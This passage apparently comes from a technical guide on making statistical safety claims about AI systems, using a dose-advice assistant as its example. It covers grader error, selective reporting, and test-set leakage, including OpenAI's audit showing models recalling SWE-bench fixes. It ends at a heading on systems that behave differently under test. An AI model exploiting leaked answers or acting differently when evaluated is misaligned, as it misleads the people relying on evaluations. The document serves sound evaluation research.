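The claim still holds, but if the experts had missed 11 of the 100, the corrected limit would have been 1.01%. The calculation is cautious because it ignores safe answers that the experts wrongly labelled unsafe.

Planted cases may be easier to spot than the ones experts miss, because someone had to recognise them as dangerous to plant them. Re-marking does not have this weakness. The company should use both methods and take planted cases from real mistakes, such as errors that pharmacists have reported, instead of inventing obvious ones.

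### Whether failure detection has to be perfect

Reliability engineers set a stricter condition. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires "perfect failure detection", even for failures masked by other failures. In the dose assistant, a display fault that cut off long answers would mask any dangerous advice at the end of them. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also requires a perfect oracle (whatever decides if a test passed or failed) and does not allow an imperfect one in exchange for lower confidence.

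The reason is that the claims in question rest on seeing no failures at all. In the earlier example of a system with 4,603 failure-free tests, a single overlooked failure would invalidate the claim, whereas the dose claim would still hold with five. But an engineer who knows the miss rate does not need a perfect oracle. If the oracle overlooks one failure in ten, whatever its kind, 5,115 clean tests support the same claim as 4,603 with a perfect one. The stricter rule makes sense when the oracle cannot detect some kinds of failure, because no number of extra tests makes up for that. Planted cases can reveal such a blind spot only if they include that kind of failure.

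### Language models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so the company may want a language model to do most of the marking. High agreement with experts is a poor reason to trust the model, because a grader that calls every answer safe would be right about 99.5% of the time on the dose questions and never catch a dangerous one. A grader's usefulness depends on the gap between its hit rate (the share of dangerous answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe answers it flags).

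Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other on the same benchmark to see whether calibrating the grader took fewer human labels than having people mark a random sample. It took fewer in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5 correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct marking.

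The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. After a small pilot shows which error rate needs more data, their method also lets the evaluator choose how many correct and incorrect cases to put in the calibration set. This justifies planting many more dangerous answers than real use would produce, provided the grader errs as often on planted cases as on real ones.

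Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether a failure rate is below a target α. Let h be the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. A system that fails at exactly the target rate would have a flagged rate of α′ = f + (h − f)α. To pass, the system must have a flagged rate below

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²h(1 − h)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

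where N is the number of answers that the model graded, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of dangerous and safe answers in the calibration set, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence.

Suppose the company uses its 3,000 expert-marked answers for calibration, and the model flags 12 of the 15 dangerous ones and 30 of the 2,985 safe ones. The model then grades 100,000 new answers. For a target of 1%, α′ is 1.79% and the flagged rate must be below 1.45%. If the estimated error rates are exactly right, the assistant will typically pass only if its true rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.56%. Grading unlimited answers would raise this only to 0.57%, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the calibration set. With the experts' marks alone, the assistant could pass with an observed rate of up to 0.67%, so adding the model's 100,000 verdicts makes the evidence slightly worse. The formula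 also relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for a hit rate measured on 15 cases.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human grades with many model grades and assumes in advance that the model's error rates fall within certain limits, which helps only if the assumption is true. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the grader search the web when it is unsure and pass the case to a person if it remains unsure. At a chosen confidence level, the error rate among the grader's verdicts stays below a set limit. That limit is weak protection against rare failures, because if 0.5% of answers are dangerous, a grader that passed every answer would meet a 1% limit.

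A grader can also make the same mistakes as the system it grades. Suppose the assistant and the grader both learned a wrong dose from the same popular web page. The grader will then pass the answers that matter most to catch. Testing it on planted errors written by people would not reveal this. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the planted errors but only 40% of the assistant's own. If it flags 15 answers with no false alarms, correcting the count with the 90% figure gives an error rate of 0.56%, when the true rate is about 1.25%. The company should measure how often the grader catches dangerous answers that the assistant produced and that people found without the grader's help. Choosing a grader from a different developer may reduce the shared mistakes, but two companies can train on the same web page.

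Asking the same model ten times does not solve the problem either, because a model that has learned the wrong dose will repeat it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated verdicts as correlated for a similar reason. In its experiments with seven models, 5.8% of the verdicts were unreadable, and the smallest model's share was 23%. Whether these were counted as positive, counted as negative or left out changed a model's error rate by up to 6.1 percentage points. The dose company's margin is 0.23 points, so it has to decide how to treat unreadable verdicts before it sees them.

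### When experts disagree about the truth

All of these corrections compare the marks with a known truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a protocol fixed beforehand settles their disagreements. Einbinder and colleagues took a majority vote as the truth, although they point out that doctors who label the same medical image may disagree about the diagnosis.

For the dose assistant, the choice of protocol can decide the outcome. Suppose three experts mark every answer. If the company counts only the answers that a majority calls dangerous, and there are 15, the limit is 0.77%. If it counts every answer that at least one expert objects to, and there are 24, the limit is 1.12% and the claim fails. Either rule can mislabel an answer, because a lone objector may be the only one who knows about a rare interaction between two medicines, or may be applying an old guideline.

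The company therefore has to choose its rule before marking begins and write it into the claim, for example "a majority of three hospital pharmacists would call at most 1% of answers dangerous". This also answers D2, the doubt that the marking guide defines "dangerous" more narrowly than the claim does. Re-marking by a similar panel can measure how consistently experts apply the rule, but not whether the majority is right about the medicine. If the experts disagree because guidelines differ between countries, the company can restrict sales to countries whose guidelines the panel used. If they disagree because nobody knows the safe dose, for instance because the medicine has never had a trial in children, the company can make the assistant refuse the question.

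## Selected cases, thresholds and results

The 0.77% limit is valid only if neither the quality of an answer nor the size of the final count affected what went into the safety case. Marking the answers correctly doesn't guarantee this, because people may still have chosen among the answers, versions or results. In the dose example, they can make such choices at four points.

| What somebody chose | Example | What the records would show |
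|---|---|---|
| Which cases to collect and mark | The company marks only answers that users rated | Missing answers, if the company logged all of them |
| Which version, prompt or threshold to keep | It tests 20 versions and keeps the best | Nothing, unless somebody kept the other results |
| Which questions the assistant answers | The assistant declines when it is unsure | The refusals |
| Which results to report | The company runs the evaluation twice and reports the better run | Nothing, unless somebody kept the other run |

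All four are undercutting defeaters, though the first counts as undermining if the safety case describes its evidence as a random sample. An unreported run can also contain a rebutting defeater, such as a count that puts the rate above 1%.

### Answers that never reached the experts

Suppose the company marks 3,000 answers that users have rated, because they are easy to find. Users rate 10% of the safe answers but only 5% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because people harmed by a wrong dose stop using the app. A true rate of 1% then looks like 0.5%. The experts find about 15 dangerous answers, and the limit comes out at 0.77% even though the assistant has no margin. If the company marks only answers that drew complaints, the rate will probably look too high, but the sample will still miss every dangerous answer that nobody recognised as dangerous.

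Automated grading can also narrow the sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. In the dose case, questions answered by a single number would stay in the sample, while questions such as "can I take this with my other tablets?", which may be harder, would drop out.

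The company can remove this defeater by drawing answers at random from a complete log and accounting for each one. Any answer that the experts cannot mark should count as dangerous. Since the claim still holds with 20 dangerous answers, at most five of the 3,000 can go unmarked.

### Twenty versions tested

Suppose the company tests 20 versions of the assistant, each on its own 3,000 questions, and every version has a true rate just above 1%. A limit at 95% confidence wrongly passes each version at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one passes is up to

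1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The exact binomial limit does a little better because counts are whole numbers. A version passes with 20 dangerous answers or fewer, which happens 3.5% of the time when the true rate is 1%, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 51%. With a stricter level, false passes still accumulate, only over more tests. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, calculate that 50 tests, each with a 1% error rate, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false pass.

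The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tries. For 20 tries, each version gets 5% / 20 = 0.25%, and the exact limit for 15 dangerous answers rises from 0.77% to about 0.98%. The claim still holds, but its margin shrinks from 0.23 to 0.02 percentage points. With 16 dangerous answers the corrected limit would be 1.03%, so the claim would fail if the experts had missed even one.

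*Learn then Test* (2021) turns this into a general procedure. For each candidate setting, the procedure computes how surprising the data would be if the setting's error rate exceeded the target, then corrects for the number of candidates. It returns a list of the settings that pass this test, with a stated chance that the list contains a bad one. The company may pick any setting on the list for other reasons, such as how often the assistant gives a useful answer.

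Fixed sequence testing, which sets the order of the tests in advance, can avoid the correction. Suppose the 20 versions differ only in how readily the assistant declines a question. The company tests them from most to least cautious, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unacceptable version only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The method works badly if the first version is a poor one, because testing then ends immediately.

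Versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same questions, so 20 tries on a shared test set count as fewer than 20 independent ones. The Bonferroni correction is valid however the results depend on each other, but it overcorrects when the versions are alike. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related models need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate. That correlation is easy to misjudge. In one family of models they trained, it was 0.90 across all test items pooled but 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard ranked by, because the smaller of two benchmarks dominated the random variation in that score. Similarity between versions is therefore not a reason to skip the correction.

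Choosing among conformal predictors causes a similar loss. A team usually prefers the model with the smallest prediction sets, but a model's sets can be small partly because its calibration scores happened to be low. In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) quote a guarantee by Yang and Kuchibhotla for a team that picks the best model without correcting for the choice. With 1,000 calibration cases, 20 models and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is only 84.7%. The actual loss may be smaller, but with many models the guarantee becomes worthless. Their own method restores the 90% guarantee by including the new case in the model selection, with each possible answer filled in, so that the selection treats it like the calibration cases. The team then doesn't need to set aside part of its data to choose a model.

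### Using the same marks again

The correction for 20 versions assumes that all 20 were fixed before anybody saw a result. But developers usually test a version, look at the result and build the next one in response. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that dividing by the number of versions then no longer gives the guarantee, because later versions depend on the test set through earlier results.

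The damage depends on how much the developers learn each time. Suppose they hear only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Whenever they build another version, the only thing they have learned is that every earlier one failed, so their habits fix the sequence of 20 versions in advance and the limit of 0.98% holds. If they carry on after a pass, each answer can send them in one of two directions. The number of versions they might have built is then

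1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575,

and a correction for all of them raises the limit to about 1.6%. If they see the exact counts, the number is far larger again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this kind of argument, based on how briefly one can describe the feedback, to prove guarantees for repeated use.

Thresholdout is a method for answering many questions from one held-out set. If the figures on the training data and the held-out data are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a trial on a small test set with five kinds of learning algorithm. Simply reusing the test set made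 the measured performance much too high, while Thresholdout reduced the error but made the figures more uncertain.

The FDA has a practical interest in this method because makers of medical devices want to test each update on the same expensive data. The noise is a serious obstacle for the dose claim, since six extra dangerous answers decide the outcome. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle also grows only with the square of the size of the set, so a scientist who generates hypotheses freely would soon reach the limit.

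Testing each version on a new set removes the dependence on earlier results but requires many more cases. By the formulas in *ease.ml/meter*, measuring 20 error rates to within one percentage point each, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 33,000 cases if the versions are fixed in advance and share one set, and about 670,000 if each version gets a new set. New sets also don't remove the effect of selection. The 64% chance of a false pass is for 20 versions tested on 20 independent sets, so each test still needs the stricter level.

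### Questions the assistant declines

Letting a system decline to answer is sensible, but refusals reduce the number of answers behind the estimated error rate. If 800 of the 3,000 marked responses were refusals, the 15 dangerous ones came from 2,200 answers, and the upper limit on the rate among answers is 1.05%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* separates the share of questions that a system answers from the error rate on those it answers. A claim about "answers in use" concerns that error rate.

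Average guarantees for prediction sets can fail badly on selected cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery data set on which conformal sets were calibrated to miss the truth at most 1% of the time. Among the sets that contained only the answer "active", more than 30% were wrong. The earlier paper behind this example, *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), found that when the target was strict, nearly all sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they could not miss. If 970 of 1,000 sets contain both answers, the ten misses that a 1% target allows all fall among the other 30, which are the only sets a chemist would act on.

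Selection is easy to correct for when the system decides whether to answer each question separately. Suppose the assistant answers whenever its confidence exceeds a level fixed beforehand, and it would answer 600 of the 1,000 calibration questions. For a 90% target, the company calibrates on those 600 alone and uses the 541st smallest score as the threshold. A new question that the assistant answers is exchangeable with those 600, so the guarantee applies to answered questions. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) takes a similar approach, with one threshold for accepting a case and a second for building the prediction sets of accepted cases.

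Other rules compare cases with each other. A hospital might take 200 questions a day, release the assistant's ten most confident answers and send the rest to a pharmacist. Whether an answer goes out then depends on the other 199 questions. For this situation Jin and Ren build a reference set:

1. Take one of the released questions.
2. Swap it with a calibration question and run the selection rule again.
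3. If the calibration question would now be among the ten, put it in the reference set.
4. Repeat this for every calibration question, then compute the threshold from the reference set alone.

The released question and its reference cases have all passed the same selection, so they are exchangeable again and the set contains the right dose at the guaranteed rate. The method, JOMI, works with any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. If the rule also uses the calibration cases' right answers, the computer has to repeat the check for each possible answer to the new question. The hospital must be able to rerun the rule, so JOMI doesn't work if a doctor picks cases on a hunch.

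The method also discards most of the calibration data, because only about one calibration question in 20 would make the top ten. That leaves about 50 reference cases out of 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% coverage requires at least 99 reference cases, and with fewer the method has to return every dose on the list.

A weaker goal is to limit the false coverage rate, the average share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the truth. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) gives a method for choosing which sets to report while limiting this rate. The weakness is clearest when there is only one new case, because a day with no selection counts as zero errors. A system that answers 2% of the time and is always wrong when it does then has a false coverage rate of 2%. The dose company should therefore ask for coverage among the questions the assistant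 answers.

More recent work trains the refusal rule together with the predictor instead of adding it afterwards. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) does this for numerical predictions, but leaves a conformal guarantee for the accepted cases to future work. A company using such a system still has to calibrate on accepted cases itself.

### Choosing what to report

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real site, even submitting identical models several times could bring an advantage. Yang and Chen report that Meta privately tested 27 variants before one release.

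The dose company could do the same with whole evaluations. Suppose it finds 15 dangerous answers in one run of 3,000 and 35 in another run of the same assistant. The combined result is 50 in 6,000, with a limit of 1.05%, so the claim fails, though it would pass on the first run alone. The company has to report both runs unless it had a reason to reject the second before it saw the count.

The confidence level is another thing people can choose after seeing the data. With 21 dangerous answers the limit is 1.01% at 95% confidence but 0.99% at 94%, so a company that changes the level can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose it always quotes the strictest of 99%, 95% and 90% that the data allow, and the true rate is just above 1%. Ignoring whole-number effects, it wrongly passes at 99% in 1% of cases, at 95% in another 4%, and at 90% in another 5%. Dividing each share by the error that the quoted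 level permits gives

0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 + 0.05/0.10 = 2.3,

where a level fixed in advance would give at most 1.

There can be honest reasons to change the error level, such as growing concern about the consequences of a false positive, which *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) mentions. Its theory and that of *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) allow the level to be chosen later if the evidence takes the form of an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the claim is false. The ratio calculated earlier for the dose claim is an e-value: 15 dangerous answers are about 104 times as probable at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. The company may therefore quote any error level down to 1/104, or just under 1%, even after seeing the count. With an ordinary test fixed in advance, the corresponding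 figure is 0.19%. In exchange for the later choice, the e-value test is also stricter at the 5% level, where it allows 17 dangerous answers and the ordinary test allows 20. The company must still have named the 0.5% rate before it saw any marks.

Conformal methods based on e-values also allow the error level to depend on the data. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this to fix the size of the prediction sets, which would suit an assistant that may name only one dose.

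### Registration, a final set and a log

The easiest protection is a plan that the company writes before anyone sees the marks. It should name the versions, the refusal rule, the treatment of unmarkable answers, the confidence level and the count at which the claim fails, here 21. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Registration is still unusual in the field, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it.

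If the company wants to keep choosing between versions, it should choose on one set of answers and test the winner once on another. It could split its 3,000 answers in half. The claim would then pass with at most 8 dangerous answers among the second 1,500, which gives an upper confidence limit of 0.96%. Correcting for 20 tries on the full set allows 15 in 3,000, which is almost the same rate. With the split, nobody needs to know how many versions there were or how much feedback the developers received, as long as nobody used the second half before the final test.

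Without a final set, the company needs a bound that covers every version at once, such as the 0.98%, and a complete log showing which versions it tried. The International Network's guide asks evaluators to record each change to a protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) template also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and stresses that trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily misconduct. The protocol in *Aegix Pulse* (2026) capped the number of changes and kept all failed attempts. It also barred the team from tuning on the final set after it was revealed and then presenting that set again as independent confirmation.

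### Choices that leave no trace

A reviewer can count refusals in the assistant's logs and can often find missing answers by comparing totals. The result itself doesn't show whether versions were discarded or runs went unreported, because 15 dangerous answers in 3,000 look the same whether they came from the first try or the twentieth. A statement that there was only one try isn't proof either, as Yang and Chen say of the counts that leaderboards might ask companies to declare.

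Only evidence about the process bears on these two: who could open the marks, when, and what the system recorded each time. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* says medical device makers are usually expected to lock test data away and have a process to prevent unauthorised access. Outside custody is stronger, because if an outside body holds the dose questions and marks and records every run, the company cannot test in private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that evaluates models on blind data sets.

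A time-stamped plan does not rule out that the company secretly ran the test before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this problem with a protocol that was tried on 14 existing models, registered on 25 March 2026, and then run on six models released later, which could not have been tested in advance. The dose company can similarly register its plan and then draw its sample only from questions that users ask after that date. It could still draw several samples and report only one, so an outsider should draw the sample.

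Where no such arrangement existed, a reviewer can at least calculate how many undisclosed versions the company could have tried before the claim failed. If the true rate were 1%, a count of 15 or fewer would occur 0.187% of the time. Dividing 5% by 0.187% gives 26.7, so the claim passes with up to 26 versions fixed in advance, and the reviewer needs evidence only that the company tried no more than that. If the experts had found 20 dangerous answers, the claim would have failed with just two versions.

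## Calibration data the system has already seen

Even with a registered plan and correct marks, a test is weak evidence if the assistant was exposed to the questions beforehand. Leakage occurs when a system gets information about test questions that it won't have about new questions in use. Two defeaters on the dose assistant's list, D6 (the questions and their answers were in the training data) and D7 (developers tuned the assistant on earlier marks for the same questions), are forms of leakage. Both undercut the step from the 15 dangerous answers to the limit of 0.77%. The count is correct, but the assistant had information in the test that it won't have with patients.

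Questions from the training data make a sample unfair when they are more common in it than in real use. Many patients ask how much paracetamol an adult may take, and the assistant has properly learned the answer in training. If one in ten marked questions and one in ten patients' questions appear in the training data, the sample is still fair.

### Five routes

Leakage breaks exchangeability because the assistant treats a new question differently from the leaked ones.

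| Route | In the dose example | What sets a new question apart |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same question, or a close copy, is in the training set and the marked set | The assistant has never practised on it |
| Several records from one source | One hospital's questions are in both sets | It comes from a hospital whose habits the assistant hasn't learned |
| Tuning on the marked set | Developers correct an earlier version's mistakes, then use the same questions again | Nobody has corrected the assistant's answer to it |
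| Public test items | The questions come from an exam whose answer key is in the training data | It has no answer key |
| Searching during the test | The assistant finds the answer key on the web while it is answering | There is no key to find |

The last route can occur even if the training data has no faults, because the system can find answers with a search tool during the test. Using the tool is legitimate if patients will also have it, unless it retrieves a page that pairs the test question with its official answer.

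With conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how much leaked calibration questions reduce coverage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration questions leaked and therefore have the lowest scores. The threshold for 90% coverage is the 901st smallest score, which is the 801st smallest of the 900 scores from questions that didn't leak. A new question's score is equally likely to land in any of the 901 positions among those 900 scores, so the prediction set contains the right dose with probability 801/901, or 88.9%. If 300 questions leaked, the probability is 601/701, or 85.7%.

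### How much leakage the dose claim can absorb

Suppose leaked questions never draw a dangerous answer. All 15 dangerous answers then came from genuine questions, and the company has to calculate the limit from the genuine questions alone. The limit is just under 1% with 2,306 genuine questions and just over 1% with 2,305, so the claim fails if at least 695 of the 3,000 questions, about 23%, had leaked. The limit would be 0.85% if 10% had leaked and 1.54% if half had.

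Exposure may prevent only some dangerous answers. If it prevents half of them, the claim holds until about 46% of the questions have leaked. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks offered four values, and only an invented private key showed which was right. Singh trained pairs of model copies, giving each copy the keys for a different half of the tasks. The copy that had seen a task's key chose the right value 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points more often than the other copy, which did no better than guessing. Most of the gain remained after Singh reworded the tasks.

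In the strongest of these cases, exposure removed only about a seventh of the errors. If it helped the dose assistant no more than that, the limit would be 0.90% even if all 3,000 questions had leaked. But Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength, so real exposure could remove a much larger share of the errors. The 23% figure assumes that it removes all of them.

It also assumes that whether a question leaked doesn't depend on how the assistant would have answered it, which is false for D7. Suppose an earlier version gave 40 dangerous answers to the 3,000 questions, and the developers trained it on the correct answers to those 40 until only 15 were still dangerous. The limit falls from 1.73% to 0.77%, but the assistant may be no better on new questions, in which case the 1.73% limit still applies to them. The drop comes from changing the answers to 25 questions, less than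 1% of the set. Changing six would be enough to turn a failing count of 21 into a pass.

### Leakage in published science

Researchers often make such mistakes without noticing. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews of research that uses machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

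The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a systematic sample. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the total as a lower bound, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls it "a vast underestimate". The shares within single reviews are more informative. The legal review found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and a radiology review found them in 39 of 50.

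Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. The first group covers poor separation of training and test data:

- no test set at all
- preparing both sets together, for example when filling in missing values
- choosing the model's input variables with the test set in view
- duplicates in both sets

The second group has only one type, in which the input reveals the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took medicine for it. The dose company would make this mistake if its stored questions included the pharmacist's reply.

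In the third group, the test set doesn't match the population of interest. The test data may predate the training data, records in the two sets may depend on each other (as when both contain images of the same patient), or the test set may be a biased sample. Some of these problems overlap with distribution shift and selection.

The pair also rechecked papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One team had filled in missing values for training and test data together, and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. When the pair corrected these errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression. No reader could have found the errors from the papers alone, and a reviewer who sees only a finished safety case could not find similar errors either.

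### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. For each task, a model reads a bug description and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for two reasons it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

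OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions missing from the description. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

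Some of the tasks were also in the models' training data. To test what the models could recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so nobody can correct the scores for contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

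Overly strict tests lower a model's score, but they helped to expose leakage, which raises it. If hidden tests require a name that the task description omits, a model can pass only by guessing the name or knowing the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the missing name.

The dose company could run a similar check by storing a few questions about an invented medicine, each with an arbitrary dose, alongside the real ones. If the assistant ever answers one of them with its stored dose, the file has leaked. If it doesn't, the file may still have leaked, since models do not memorize everything they train on.

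### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, on six sets of medical questions and recorded when the agent retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%, which is slightly above the maximum at which the dose claim would still hold. On the other five sets the share was between 1% and 8%.

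The agent answered about 95% of those 507 questions correctly and about 85% of the rest. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect. Wang and her co-authors estimate the gain in overall accuracy at up to 4 percentage points.

Overall accuracy can make leakage look harmless. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Safety cases depend on error counts, and it made one error with search and three without. With 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance, but a team that looked only at accuracy would not think to investigate it.

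### Tests for contamination

A common test for whether a model has already seen a question gives it the first part and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test is wrong, using seven models and mathematics problems. When the models received the first 80% of each problem, the test flagged 8.6% of recent competition problems, even though it required an exact match. It flagged 6.2% of the 30 newest problems, which no model could have seen. Many of these problems end in a stock phrase such as "Find m+n", which is easy to complete without having seen the problem. With 60% of the text or less, exact matching raised no false alarms.

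The test may also miss leakage. Earlier researchers found that one model could complete 54.6% of a public problem set exactly. Anand found almost no distinctive recall in a second model, which developers had built by training the first one further. Anand raises the possibility that the second model kept the benefit of having seen the problems but lost the ability to recite them.

Other methods do not ask the model to recite anything. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three statistical detectors on 25 models, many with known training data. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, counting inconclusive ones as failures. One detector, dataset inference, looks for signs that the suspect questions are more familiar to a model than a reference set it has never seen. On OLMo 2, a model with public training data, it wrongly reported training on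 two question sets, apparently because the suspect and reference questions differed in style or difficulty. On seven medical models, it failed every time to detect training on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

At the 80% setting, the completion test has a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, so it would flag about 258 of the dose company's 3,000 questions even if none had leaked. A clean result would not be strong evidence that the questions were unseen either, because the detectors miss so many leaks.

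### Keeping the questions away from the system

Prevention is more reliable than detection, but each method leaves a gap.

| Method | What it deals with | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after training ended | Training on the questions themselves | Old questions in new words, and later updates trained on user logs |
| A private set | Public copies and answers found by search | Developers with access, and a provider that receives the questions during a test |
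| Splits by source and time | One person's or hospital's records on both sides | Links that nobody recorded, such as two hospitals using the same leaflet |
| Searching the training data for overlap | Exact and close copies | Paraphrases, translations and knowledge learned from another model's output |
| Comparing old and new questions | Large effects on answers | Small effects on rare failures |

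It is hard to guarantee that test questions are new. According to Anand, some problems from a 2025 mathematics competition resembled ones that were already online before the contest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that later web crawls may also pick up questions that were new when the test was written. OpenAI recommends privately written tests, passwords on published data sets and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find a test file and remove it from their training data. Canary strings work only if they survive copying and the developer looks for them.

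Comparing old and new questions is a weak test of the dose claim because dangerous answers are rare. If 23% of the old questions had leaked, a dangerous rate of 0.50% on the old questions would mean a rate of 0.65% on new ones. To detect that difference four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would need about 31,000 questions of each kind. With even 3,000 new questions, it could calculate the limit from those alone. Comparing the model's confidence instead of its errors makes better use of small samples. *LastingBench* (2025) describes one such test, PaCoST, which compares confidence on the original questions with confidence on new counterparts.

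### What the developer can see

A developer with the training data can measure leakage directly by searching it for the marked questions. The search should look for similar meaning as well as similar words, since exact matching misses paraphrases. Suppose the developer searches thoroughly for 100 of the marked questions, chosen at random, and finds five. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each limit, at most 11.3% of the questions leaked and the limit on dangerous marks is 0.82%. The corrected limit is 0.82% / 0.887, or 0.93%, so the claim still holds. This calculation does not cover whether anybody tuned the assistant on the marked answers, which the developer can check in access logs and training records.

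Outsiders usually can't do any of this, because they don't have the data. Searching public sources can give a very misleading answer. Anand took a 15-word passage from the middle of each of 346 mathematics problems and found 183 of the passages in the full training data of OLMo 2. Only 28 of those were in a large collection of ordinary web text. The rest were mostly in specialised mathematical data, which outsiders could search only because OLMo 2's developers had published it. Commercial search agents raise a similar problem, since they typically list the pages they cite but not everything they retrieved.

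The dose company may not have access to all the training data either. If it built the assistant on another firm's model, it can search its own training data but not that firm's, so its statement that the questions were new covers only the later stage of training.

A reviewer without access can still avoid the question of whether the system has seen the test data by having new patient questions collected after the developer has frozen the version, and having experts mark the answers. This requires another 3,000 marks, and if the developer trains an update on those questions, they become useless for the next test. For marks that already exist, the reviewer has to ask the developer for the search results, the dates and sources of the training data, and the logs showing who opened the marked set. Zarzecki et al. similarly conclude that, for benchmarks, statistical detection can supplement records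 of where the training data came from but cannot replace them.

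## Adversaries, and systems that behave differently under test

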